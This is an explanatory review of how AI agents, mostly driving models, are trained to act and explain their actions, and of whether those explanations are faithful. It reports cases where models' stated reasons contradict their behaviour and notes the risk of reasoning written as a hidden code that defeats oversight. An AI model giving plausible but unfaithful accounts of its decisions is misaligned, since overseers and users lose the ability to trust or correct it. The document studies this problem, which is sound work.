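# Agents that learn to act and to explain their actions, and how to keep the explanation true to the behaviour

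## Agents that act and say why

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents also produce an explanation, meaning any language that states what the agent is doing or why, whether it comes before, during or after the action. Engineers usually train one model, or several models with shared parts, to produce both the action and the explanation, which is called joint training. Driving is a clear example because a car's actions are easy to measure. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to paint a cyclist into a road scene and gave the scene to Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The model wrote that it would yield, but it then produced a path that steered without slowing down. Another model given the same cyclist wrote that it needed to slow down, but sped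 up.

Both sentences were sensible, but they had little to do with the driving. Nothing in the usual training makes the agent state what caused its action.

### The parts of such an agent

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. This rule is encoded in the numerical settings of a neural network, which training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers take a model that already has general training and train it further to imitate examples, such as recordings of human drivers or written accounts of what those drivers did. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different outputs, each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

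A reward can come from a formula or from a critic, which is a second model that scores the agent's outputs. Here, the critic scores how consistent the agent's words are with its action. For driving, a common formula uses trajectory error, also called average displacement error (ADE). ADE is the average distance between two paths at matching moments, usually the predicted path and a human driver's, and does not take the agent's explanation into account. If the predicted path stays one metre to the left of the driver's, the ADE is one metre.

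A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so the answer can draw on the trace, though it may not. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces that need not mean anything to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself.

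A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends this machinery to controlling robots or vehicles. It takes images and text and outputs actions, often with text as well. In the driving planner that Foutter and colleagues trained, each action is a list of 24 positions and headings covering the next six seconds.

### What people want from the words

In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) gives trust, debugging and responsible deployment as reasons to explain an agent's strategy, but warns that fluent language may instead give people "a false sense of understanding". How much harm that does depends on what people use the explanation for.

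An inaccurate explanation can mislead engineers who are debugging an agent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the reasoning trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the trace will look for a failure in detection, when the fault is in classification. Trusting traces in this way is fairly common. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7 per cent of them based their method or safety case on the assumption that the trace was a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 out of 37 did so.

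Oversight also depends on explanations being faithful. A supervisor can scan faithful explanations for unwanted reasoning, such as the racial or gender bias, deception and power-seeking mentioned in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024). Unfaithful explanations leave the supervisor reading what *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls "a fabricated paper trail".

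People also want to know what the agent will do next. Simulatability is the degree to which an outsider who reads the explanation can predict the agent's behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of simulation. In forward simulation, the outsider predicts an output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the outsider sees one decision with its explanation and predicts the decision on an altered input.

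Results on counterfactual simulation are mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Reading a model's explanation eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of predictors' errors, but 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of two untuned Qwen models on open-ended prompts, where the explanations were meant to account for unusual behaviour and mistakes. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Mayne and colleagues mostly used short profiles with a handful of features, for which a model can state a simple rule. An agent working in the world seems closer to the open-ended case.

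Trust is harder to assess, since more of it is not always better. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly and only the commentary varied. Viewers still trusted the driving less when the commentary was wrong. Their confidence in it averaged 5.16 out of 10 with accurate commentary, 3.68 when the commentary gave a wrong reason (such as a cyclist when the car was braking for a pedestrian), and 2.84 when it also named the wrong manoeuvre.

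Unlike those viewers, who could see the road, the participants studied by Palod and colleagues could not check the answers for themselves. They were high-school graduates judging AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics, and half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3 per cent of answers shown alone, 64.5 per cent of those shown with a reasoning trace, and 66.0 per cent of those shown with a justification written after the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their figures support this better for justifications than for traces. The precision and recall they report imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53 per cent to 58 with justifications but only to 55 with traces, while acceptance of right answers rose from 61 per cent to about 75 in both cases. With 25 people per condition,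 differences of a few points are weak evidence.

### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out two terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A text generator that learns from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they will be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds.

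Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it sounds sensible, because anyone who could tell by reading it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A few sentences about a very large computation must leave things out, so a determined sceptic can always find an input on which they mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked for a graded measure that would show where an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, but six years later the field has not settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

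People have a similar difficulty explaining themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that subjects are sometimes unaware that a stimulus affected their response. They argued that people asked to explain a response judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than looking inward, and that their reports are accurate only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. Not all psychologists have agreed. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, took Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Researchers have an advantage with an AI agent because they can give the same agent the same scene again with one thing changed.

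### Agreement, dependence and disclosure

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. With interventions, researchers can split faithfulness into narrower relations and check each separately.

- **Agreement**: the action taken is the one the explanation describes.
- **Dependence**: changing the explanation changes the action to match.
- **Disclosure**: the explanation names the factors that in fact changed the decision.

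Other papers use different terms for agreement, dependence and disclosure. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) calls agreement "correlational faithfulness" and dependence "causal faithfulness". Its simulated agent reported its beliefs while it searched a set of rooms for a particular duck. Robotics papers tend to use "reasoning-action alignment" or "consistency" for agreement. Siegel and colleagues also use "causal" for dependence, and their "explanatory faithfulness" corresponds to disclosure.

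An invented example shows how one of these relations can hold without another. A car follows another car towards a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping out, and its model outputs "I will stop because of the pedestrian." A researcher runs the scene twice more, once with the text changed to "I will drive on" and once with the pedestrian erased from the image.

| What the car does | With the text changed | With the pedestrian erased | Which relations hold |
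|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves round the pedestrian without slowing | Still swerves | Goes straight on | Disclosure only |
| Stops | Still stops | Drives on | Agreement and disclosure |
| Stops | Drives on | Still stops, because the car ahead is braking | Agreement and dependence |

A car that stops regardless of what its text says may be perfectly safe, but people cannot supervise it by correcting the text. Dependence also requires the explanation to come before the action, whereas a commentary written afterwards can still provide disclosure. Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure dependence and disclosure separately. Stronger models may solve more and more tasks without written reasoning, which would make dependence hard to secure. A model might also come to use words differently from people, through drift or as a hidden code, so that its actions would follow the text faithfully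 while the text misinformed readers.

A disclosure requirement must also be defined carefully, because an agent could satisfy a loose one by listing everything in view. Siegel and colleagues noticed that an explanation that repeats the entire input omits no cause but is uninformative. Cheah and colleagues therefore ask that an explanation mention a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures this by degree, comparing the size of each concept's real effect on the answer with the effect the explanations imply.

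*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that, because explanations compress, one that leaves out an influential cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. That seems right for minor influences, but it is less persuasive when the missing factor determined the action, like the braking car in the table's last row. A reader who trusts that explanation will wrongly expect the agent to drive on once the pedestrian has gone.

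Barez and colleagues use a longer list of conditions. Each step of the reasoning should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the explanation should disclose every critical cause. They add soundness, which means the reasoning should be correct by the relevant standards, but they do not strictly require it, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

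### Plans, beliefs and reasons

An explanation often contains several kinds of statement, and a test that suits one kind can miss a fault in another. Most explanations mix these kinds together, but Foutter and colleagues put them in separate fields: a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a pair of labels for the manoeuvre, such as "yield" and "lane keeping".

"I will stop" states a plan, and a single recording is enough to check whether the speed falls to zero. "I will yield" is slightly harder to check because someone must decide how much slowing counts, but the Alpamayo case is clear. Anyone with the text and the path can see that the plan failed, without knowing how the model works.

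When an agent says "the road is clear", it states a belief. Whether the belief is true and whether the agent acts on it are separate questions, and the camera image can settle only the first. In the example from Barez and colleagues, "no obstacles ahead" is misleading because the car's vision system had registered something where the cyclist was. If the system had missed the cyclist altogether, the same statement would be false but faithful, and it would direct engineers to the fault in the vision system. Finding the belief somewhere inside the agent is not enough to show that the agent acts on it. Roy and colleagues make this point about decoders, add-on networks that translate an agent's internal state into readable form. A decoder can show that information is present, but not whether the agent uses it. To find that out, a researcher has to change the belief and see whether the behaviour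 changes accordingly.

The explanation "because of the pedestrian" implies that the agent would have acted differently without the pedestrian, so no single recording can confirm it, however well the words match the action. Mayne and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model's answer was to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of "not taking active measures". On its own, the answer is consistent with that explanation. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model's answer was to swerve, which contradicts the principle.

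## How one model produces both an action and an explanation

For the action to depend on the explanation, the model must produce the explanation first and feed it into the part that chooses the action. One model can produce both outputs in four main ways, and a fifth design uses a separate model to write the explanation. A short formula summarises each design, where o is what the agent observes, a is its action, z is its explanation, and p(a | o) is the probability of the action given the observation. Anything to the right of the bar can influence what is to the left, though a model may learn to ignore it.

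### Two outputs from one memory

The simplest design produces the action and the explanation in parallel. The model keeps an internal memory, m, of what it has observed. Two small output networks, called heads, each take m as input.

p(a, z | m) = p(a | m) p(z | m)

The action head never receives the text, so the action cannot depend on the text and will not change if the text is edited. Because the two heads share a memory, the explanation can agree with the action, but the two can still differ by chance. Suppose the memory leads to an 80 per cent chance that the agent stops and a 20 per cent chance that it drives on, and the explanation head describes each action with the same probabilities. If the two heads draw their outputs separately, the explanation matches the action only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

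Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, used this design to test whether learning to explain helps an agent learn to act. Their agents entered a simulated room with four objects and had to pick the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. During training, the simulator supplied sentences about the object in front of the agent and, after each choice, about why it was right or wrong. The explanation head had to predict these sentences. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90 per cent of the time in both a flat and a three-dimensional world. Agents without this training learned part of the flat version and did little better than chance in three dimensions.

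The content of the sentences also affected what the agents learned. In one experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could find it by any of the three. Lampinen and colleagues trained separate agents for each feature, using sentences that mentioned only that feature, then tested them in rooms where each feature identified a different object. These agents chose by the feature in their sentences more than 85 per cent of the time, whereas agents trained without sentences favoured colour.

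Language changed the behaviour of these agents only through training, which adjusted the memory that both heads use. Deleting the explanation head after training would not change how the agent acts. So a model acting better after it also learns to explain is not evidence that its actions follow its explanations. Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving agents the explanations as input, which did not help. They suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than a sentence it has to predict.

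Some recent systems still use parallel outputs. In the driving model OmniDrive, the planning head does not receive the model's reasoning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can let the explanation influence later actions by feeding it back into the memory.

### Action first, explanation second

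A model can also choose the action and then explain it.

p(a, z | o) = p(a | o) p(z | a, o)

When the model generates the explanation with the action as input, it avoids the mismatch that comes from sampling the two independently. The explanation still cannot influence the action it describes, although it can influence later actions if it stays in the model's input. Having the action as input also makes it easy for the model to generate a plausible reason for it, regardless of the real cause, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued that people do.

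A single model can learn to produce either the action or the explanation first. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, tried both orders on Language-Table, a dataset in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board. Given an image and a long-term goal, such as making a smiley face out of the blocks, their model outputs a sentence about the next step and a movement for the arm. Language models output tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, so Wulff and colleagues divided the possible movements into bins and gave each bin its own token.

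Wulff and colleagues compared the model's movements with an expert's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements point the same way and averages 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.038 when the model produced the action first and 0.011 when it produced the sentence first. They conclude that putting the action first makes the actions more accurate. But both figures are so close to zero that the model had hardly learned which way to push, and its average squared error was the same in both orders. The sentences don't show which order is better either, because one standard measure of overlap with the reference captions favoured putting the action first and another favoured putting the sentence first.

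### Explanation first, action second

Reasoning traces reverse the order, and this makes dependence possible.

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

In principle, a model can behave the same way whether it generates the action or the explanation first. The joint probability of an action and an explanation can be factorised in either order, so two ideal models, one trained in each order, would produce any given pairing at the same rate. Recordings of their outputs would therefore not distinguish them, but changing the explanation during generation could. Replacing "I will stop" with "I will drive on" might change the action of the model that explains first, but it cannot affect the model that acts first, because that model has already chosen its action.

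Whether the text affects the action depends on training, because the model chooses the action from both the scene and the text. If the scene alone is enough to choose well, training can leave p(a | z, o) equal to p(a | o), so the text has no effect.

Wulff and colleagues also compared models that output a sentence and a movement with models that output only the movement. With 10 bins for each direction of movement, adding the sentence raised cosine similarity to the expert's movement from 0.006 to 0.145, and with 25 bins it rose from −0.011 to 0.097. With 50 bins, adding the sentence helped only if the model had first practised answering questions about robot scenes, when similarity rose from 0.011 to 0.160. Wulff and colleagues infer that actions benefit from transparency, but even 0.160 is a weak match, and the gain could come from shared training, as it did for Lampinen's agents. Wulff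 and colleagues scored the sentences against captions but not against the model's own movements, and they point out that nothing guarantees that the description fits the movement.

An older experiment in a simpler world gives better evidence that actions can follow text. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) used BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which an agent carries out written missions such as fetching a key or opening a door. The agent sees only the 49 squares in front of it. A hand-written program that can solve any BabyAI mission supplied a million example runs. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal state at each step into a phrase, such as "open red door to explore", which they called a thought.

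One network learned to generate the thought, and another learned to choose the action given the mission, the observations and the thought. Training minimised this quantity, summed over the steps of each run:

−α log p(z | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(a | mission, observations, z)

Each term grows when the model assigns a low probability to the example's thought or action. The weight α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count relative to the actions.

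The resulting agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one that imitated only the actions. It also beat a version with the same architecture but no training on thoughts, so its advantage did not come from size alone. When the agent did something other than move around, such as pick up an object, it almost always stated the action in its thoughts first, even on missions much harder than those in training.

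Hu and Clune then replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, and the agent succeeded in almost every environment. Only the text had changed, so the actions must have depended on it. However, the solver's thoughts always suited the scene, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would also follow text that contradicts what it sees.

Hu and Clune at first trained the action network only with the solver's correct thoughts as input. When the agent later had to generate its own thoughts, it often got stuck alternating between wrong plans, because its actions depended on its thoughts and it had never practised recovering from a mistaken one. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

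### Text and actions in one stream

An agent that acts for a long time may need to explain itself more than once. In an interleaved design, text and actions alternate. If h₁ is everything in the model's input at the first step, h₂ everything at the second, and so on, the factorisation is:

p(z₁ | h₁) p(a₁ | z₁, h₁) p(z₂ | h₂) p(a₂ | z₂, h₂) …

Any of the explanations can be empty. Because h₂ contains the earlier text, a sentence can influence actions many steps after the model writes it. A researcher who changes only the latest sentence may therefore underestimate how much the text affects the model's actions.

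*ReAct* (2022) popularised this pattern for agents that work in text. It gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few examples of mixed thoughts and actions and left the timing of the thoughts to the model, with no further training. *Think Before You Act* (Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to do something similar in BabyAI. Each token the model generates is either an action or part of a caption, such as the next subgoal. The model adds each caption token to its input and keeps generating until it produces an action token, which the agent carries out.

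On BabyAI's hardest level, this model succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time, against 73.6 per cent for a model without captions. On an easier level it did slightly worse (96.4 against 97.9 per cent), and on the simplest the two models did equally well. Mezghani and colleagues think captions help mainly when a task needs long-term planning. How much they help is uncertain, because the result without captions has a standard error of eight percentage points over three training runs. As with Lampinen's agents, we cannot tell from the higher score whether the captions guided the actions or only improved training.

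### How driving models pass text to the planner

Current driving models generate the explanation first, then produce the path with more specialised methods. Writing the path's coordinates as ordinary text works badly. In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model scored 42.23 when it wrote the path as text and 77.74 with a separate planner, on a simulated driving benchmark that scores route completion and deducts points for infractions. In AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and ORION, the text can influence the path, but each model does this differently.

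*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct way of producing both an action and an explanation. It adds 2,048 action tokens to a language model's vocabulary, each standing for a short movement with a change of position and heading. The model generates its reasoning and then a string of action tokens in one sequence. Each action token can depend on the camera images, the vehicle's state, the navigation instruction, the reasoning and the earlier action tokens.

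AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple scenes, which replaces the reasoning with a fixed phrase indicating that none is needed. Reinforcement learning then penalises unnecessary reasoning. This saves computing time, but in fast mode the car gives no reason for how it drives.

In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model takes in images and the vehicle's recent motion and writes the reasoning, usually a sentence linking a driving decision to its cause. A separate decoder then produces the path by flow matching, which starts from random noise and reshapes it step by step. The path is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, a tenth of a second apart, which equations of vehicle motion convert into positions. *Alpamayo-R1* gives speed and physical realism as reasons for not writing positions as text. The decoder works from the vision-language model's internal processing of the scene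 and the reasoning, so editing a sentence of the reasoning can change the path. Alpamayo-1.5, which steered past the painted cyclist without slowing, has the same architecture.

ORION puts a narrower channel between the words and the path. Its language model answers a series of questions about the scene, the history and the right manoeuvre, and then produces a special planning token. The model represents this token internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If s is that embedding, the factorisation is:

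p(z | o) p(s | z, o) p(a | s)

ORION's planner receives s, not the words of the answers. They can still affect the path, because the language model has both the words and the scene in its input when it forms s. But nothing forces s to preserve the content of the answers. The planner's part of the training objective compares its output with the recorded path and penalises collisions and leaving the road, but does not refer to the answers.

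Fu and colleagues also measured how much the question-answering contributed. When trained on driving alone, the model scored 74.10 and completed 44.7 per cent of routes successfully. Adding the questions and answers raised these figures to 77.74 and 54.6 per cent. They rightly present this as a benefit of training both tasks together, but Lampinen's agents also gained from language, even though their words had no way to affect their actions.

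Even when a model's reasoning text can influence its path, the effect can be very small. When Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models, the paths changed much less than when they blanked the camera input.

Other recent designs generate actions less directly from the finished text. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) uses learned queries that extract information from the language model and produce a stretch of driving in one step, which is faster than generating it token by token. In *AutoMoT* (2026), the reasoning and action parts exchange information at every layer but can run at different rates. If the reasoning updates more slowly, an action might draw on text about a scene that has already changed.

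Some researchers have built models that reason without words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers too many movements to give much information about the next one. Their model reasons in lists of numbers that it never converts to text, and they removed connections that would let the action generator bypass this reasoning. Its average success on subtasks was 40.4 per cent higher than an established VLA's on one real robot and 26.3 per cent higher on another. *Think Less, Act Early* also replaces written reasoning with internal variables, citing the computation that text requires and the errors that build up over several steps. Such models may depend heavily on their reasoning, but they give people no explanation to read.

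### A separate explainer

Instead of training an agent to explain itself, engineers can have another model watch it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, built an explainer that needs only the situations an agent meets and the actions it takes. If D is that record and q is the explainer, the factorisation is:

p(a | o) q(z | o, a, D)

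The explainer fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, that imitates the agent. For each action, it extracts the tests that lead to that action and has a language model put them into words. In a simulated rescue, for example, an engineer robot heading east might be exploring or going to clear rubble. If the tree tests only for unexplored rooms, the explanation is that the robot is exploring.

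Zhang and colleagues tested this on agents with hand-written rules, so they knew the real strategy. In ambiguous situations with an exploring agent, the explanations identified the right strategy 90 per cent of the time when the language model was given the tree's tests, and never when it was given raw examples of behaviour instead. With an agent that prioritised rescue, the tree-based version was slightly worse at identifying the strategy behind long-term goals (70 against 75 per cent), but each figure comes from only 20 cases. People who read the tree-based explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately.

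Training a decision tree to copy an agent's recorded choices works with any agent and cannot harm its performance, but the explanation describes the tree rather than the agent. The tree can make the same choices while testing for different things, especially when two features usually occur together. If pedestrians appear in the recordings at every crossing and nowhere else, a tree that tests for crossings will match an agent that brakes for pedestrians.

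None of these designs guarantees agreement, dependence or disclosure. They determine only which of the three are possible.

| Design | Agreement | Dependence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel outputs | Possible, through the shared memory | Impossible without feedback into the memory | Possible |
| Action first | Possible, because the text can draw on the action | Impossible for the action described | Possible |
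| Explanation first | Possible | Possible, unless the model ignores the text | Possible |
| Interleaved | Possible | Possible, for later actions too | Possible, except where the model writes nothing |
| Separate explainer | Possible | Impossible | Possible, if the imitation uses the same factors as the agent |

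## Where the agent's explanations come from in training

In all of these designs, the agent learns to explain itself from examples. Engineers have taken these examples from teachers giving instructions, players thinking aloud, people watching recorded drives and, increasingly, other AI models. The examples all describe the reasons of someone other than the agent, or a guess at those reasons.

### A teacher's instructions

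In some forms of reinforcement learning, a teacher tells the agent what to do while it practises, so that it learns faster. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) reuses the teacher's phrases as explanations. In this method, called Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, an agent that was told to "fall to the left" during training later uses the same phrase to tell people what it is about to do.

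They tried this on a version of Lunar Lander, a video game in which a rocket has to land softly between two flags. The teacher was a simple rule that gave the instruction −1 ("fall to the left") when the rocket was to the right of the flags, +1 ("fall to the right") when it was to the left, and 0 ("fall straight down") otherwise.

Nobody tells the agent which movements these numbers refer to, and a learner often fails to do as it is told. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that scored well had probably followed its instructions. They keep only the highest-scoring games and calculate, for each moment t, how the state of the game s changed over the next 60 steps:

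Δs = s(t + 60) − s(t)

A clustering program sorts these changes into eight groups of similar movements. For each group, the method averages the instructions the teacher gave at those moments, then rescales the averages to run from −1 to 1. A group of movements that mostly followed "fall to the right" ends up near 1. Groups with mixed instructions get values in between, so the agent can express "slightly to the right" even though the teacher had only three phrases.

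The agent simulates its next 60 steps to choose what to announce. It takes the action its policy rates highest, uses the game's physics engine to compute the resulting state, and repeats. The total change falls into one of the eight groups, and the agent displays that group's value.

Nine students who had never played the game then watched the first 20 frames of 20 landings, with the flags removed, and guessed where the rocket would come down. Five of them also saw the agent's announcements. Accuracy differed significantly between the students who saw the announcements and those who did not in only two landings. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line at first and later swerved far to the right. The announcements had pointed right from the start, so the students who saw them guessed better. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left while the announcements stayed near zero, and the students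 who saw them wrongly expected it to fall straight down. Fukuchi and colleagues attribute this error to the method's groups, most of which described movements to the right, leaving few ways to describe a drift to the left.

The study is too small to show whether the announcements help overall. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. But the second landing is a useful example of how an explanation can fail even when the simulation behind it is accurate. The simulation used the game's own physics engine, so the agent's forecast was right and only the translation into words was wrong.

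Even a correct announcement gives the outcome but not the reason for it. The teacher said "fall to the left" because the flags were on the left. Someone who hears the agent say the same phrase may assume that the agent is heading for the flags, but the method never checks what the agent is responding to.

### The moving target

Training keeps changing the policy, so an explanation learned for an earlier policy may not fit the current one. Fukuchi and colleagues pointed out this problem in an earlier system by Hayes and Shah, which answered questions using a statistical model of an agent's behaviour and assumed that the behaviour would stay the same. Fukuchi and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because its simulation always uses the current policy. But it still translates movements into phrases using groups made from old games. If the agent mostly went right in those games and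 had since learned to drift left, its movements would still be described with the old groups.

In a follow-up, *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2017), Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues built the translation from games the agent played early in its training, then tested it after the agent had trained further. They report that an improved version of the method still worked.

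That result is encouraging for explanations that state where an agent is going, since "left" means the same thing for a novice and an expert. Explanations that give the agent's reasons are harder to keep true. A novice lander might fire its left engine whenever it tilts, and learn to say "I am correcting my tilt". With practice it might start to steer by the flags instead, but still fire the same engine at many of the same moments. Simulating the new policy would show where the lander will go, but not that its stated reason is out of date.

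A driving model's explanations can stop matching its behaviour when developers first train it to imitate written explanations and then use reinforcement learning to improve only its path. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The later version often drove closer to the human's path even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. This shows that a model's driving can improve without its reasoning improving, but it doesn't prove that the two no longer match, because a model can carry out the same decision more precisely.

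### Players thinking aloud

People who perform a task seem better placed to explain it than a teacher's rule. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. The players matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers turned the pairs into a grammar, a set of rules that generates a similar sentence for any move, and trained a neural network to produce the right sentence given the move and the state of the game before and after it. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the correct rule between 69 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common rule.

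An explanation counted as correct if it was what a human player would have said after the same move. Ehsan and colleagues define rationalisation as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they accept that the result need not reflect how the algorithm decides. They argue that people also often invent plausible reasons on the spot, and that others still find those reasons informative. When 53 adults compared three robots that behaved identically, they preferred the one that rationalised to one that only announced its moves and one that displayed numbers. One participant felt able to get into the rationalising robot's mind, although its sentences came from a model of what human players say.

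A larger experiment shows how far such explanations can depart from the information an agent uses. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players by pausing the game after every move. They trained one explainer that saw only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog and another that saw the whole board. A simple reinforcement learning agent can play well with a limited window like the first explainer's. But when 65 people compared the two kinds of explanation, 48 had more confidence in an agent with the whole-board explanations and 15 in one with the narrower ones. Most also preferred the whole-board explanations for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

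So engineers who choose explanations by popularity may choose ones that cite cars and logs the agent never observes. These studies could not have detected that fault, because participants judged explanations of human players' moves in the videos, not an agent's. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022) later used a similar standard in *Human language explanation for a decision making agent via automated rationale generation*, assessing explanations in the game Pong and a grid world by how closely they matched an expert's.

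### Bystanders describing a drive

Drivers can't easily pause to explain every manoeuvre, so Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, had people who were not in the car write the explanations. Their dataset, BDD-X, contains more than 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 dashcam videos. Paid online workers who knew US traffic rules imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each manoeuvre, they wrote what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane") and, in a separate box, why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). *X-Blocks* (2026) reports that numerous studies of driving explanations have used BDD-X as a benchmark.

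A model trained on BDD-X learns what an onlooker would say about a human driver, then uses those words to explain its own driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' explanations are post-hoc rationalisations and that nobody can collect a human account of what the car's controller was "thinking".

The workers could also rewind and fast-forward the video, so they could see how a manoeuvre turned out before explaining it. Many of their reasons are predictable from the manoeuvre alone. Kim and colleagues took pairs of workers who had described an action in identical words and compared their reasons using a standard score for word overlap. The paired reasons scored 200.72, and a reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 136.72. A model could therefore imitate these explanations fairly well by learning the usual reason for each manoeuvre, without finding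 the actual cause in the scene.

Kim and colleagues tried to tie the explanations to the controller by making the explainer attend to the same parts of the image. This made little difference to human judges' ratings. They rated 66.0 per cent of explanations correct for the better of two tied versions, 62.4 per cent for the other, and 64.0 per cent for an untied version. On 250 clips, the better tied version led the untied one by five clips. The judges were assessing whether an explanation suited the video, and an untied explainer can produce suitable explanations just as well.

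*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduces a later dataset of 9.5 hours of driving in London with live commentary from the driver, which annotators combined with their own judgement. The resulting explanations are closer to the driver's reasons than an onlooker's would be, but they still describe a human's reasons rather than the model's.

### Explanations written by another AI model

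Human annotation is slow, and VLAs need a great deal of text, so many developers now have a second AI model write it. They usually show that model a finished action and ask for the reasons. In one prompt, *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes a robot that has already completed a household task and asks the model why each step should be taken "now", with reasoning consistent with what the robot did. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) used the language model Qwen3.7-Max to write a reason for each step of simulated runs that a program had carried out. The program followed a fixed sequence of actions, so it had no verbal reasons for the model to recover.

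NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* has one of the most careful versions of this process. It reports three faults in earlier driving datasets. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited irrelevant background such as sunny weather, and some referred to events that had not happened yet, because the annotator had seen the entire video. To avoid these faults, *Alpamayo-R1* builds each explanation around a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. A model such as GPT-5 receives the two seconds of video before that moment and lists factors that might matter. It then uses the next six seconds and the car's recorded path to identify the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes. It keeps the factors that seem to have influenced that decision and writes a short explanation. Human-verified examples make up roughly a tenth of the data.

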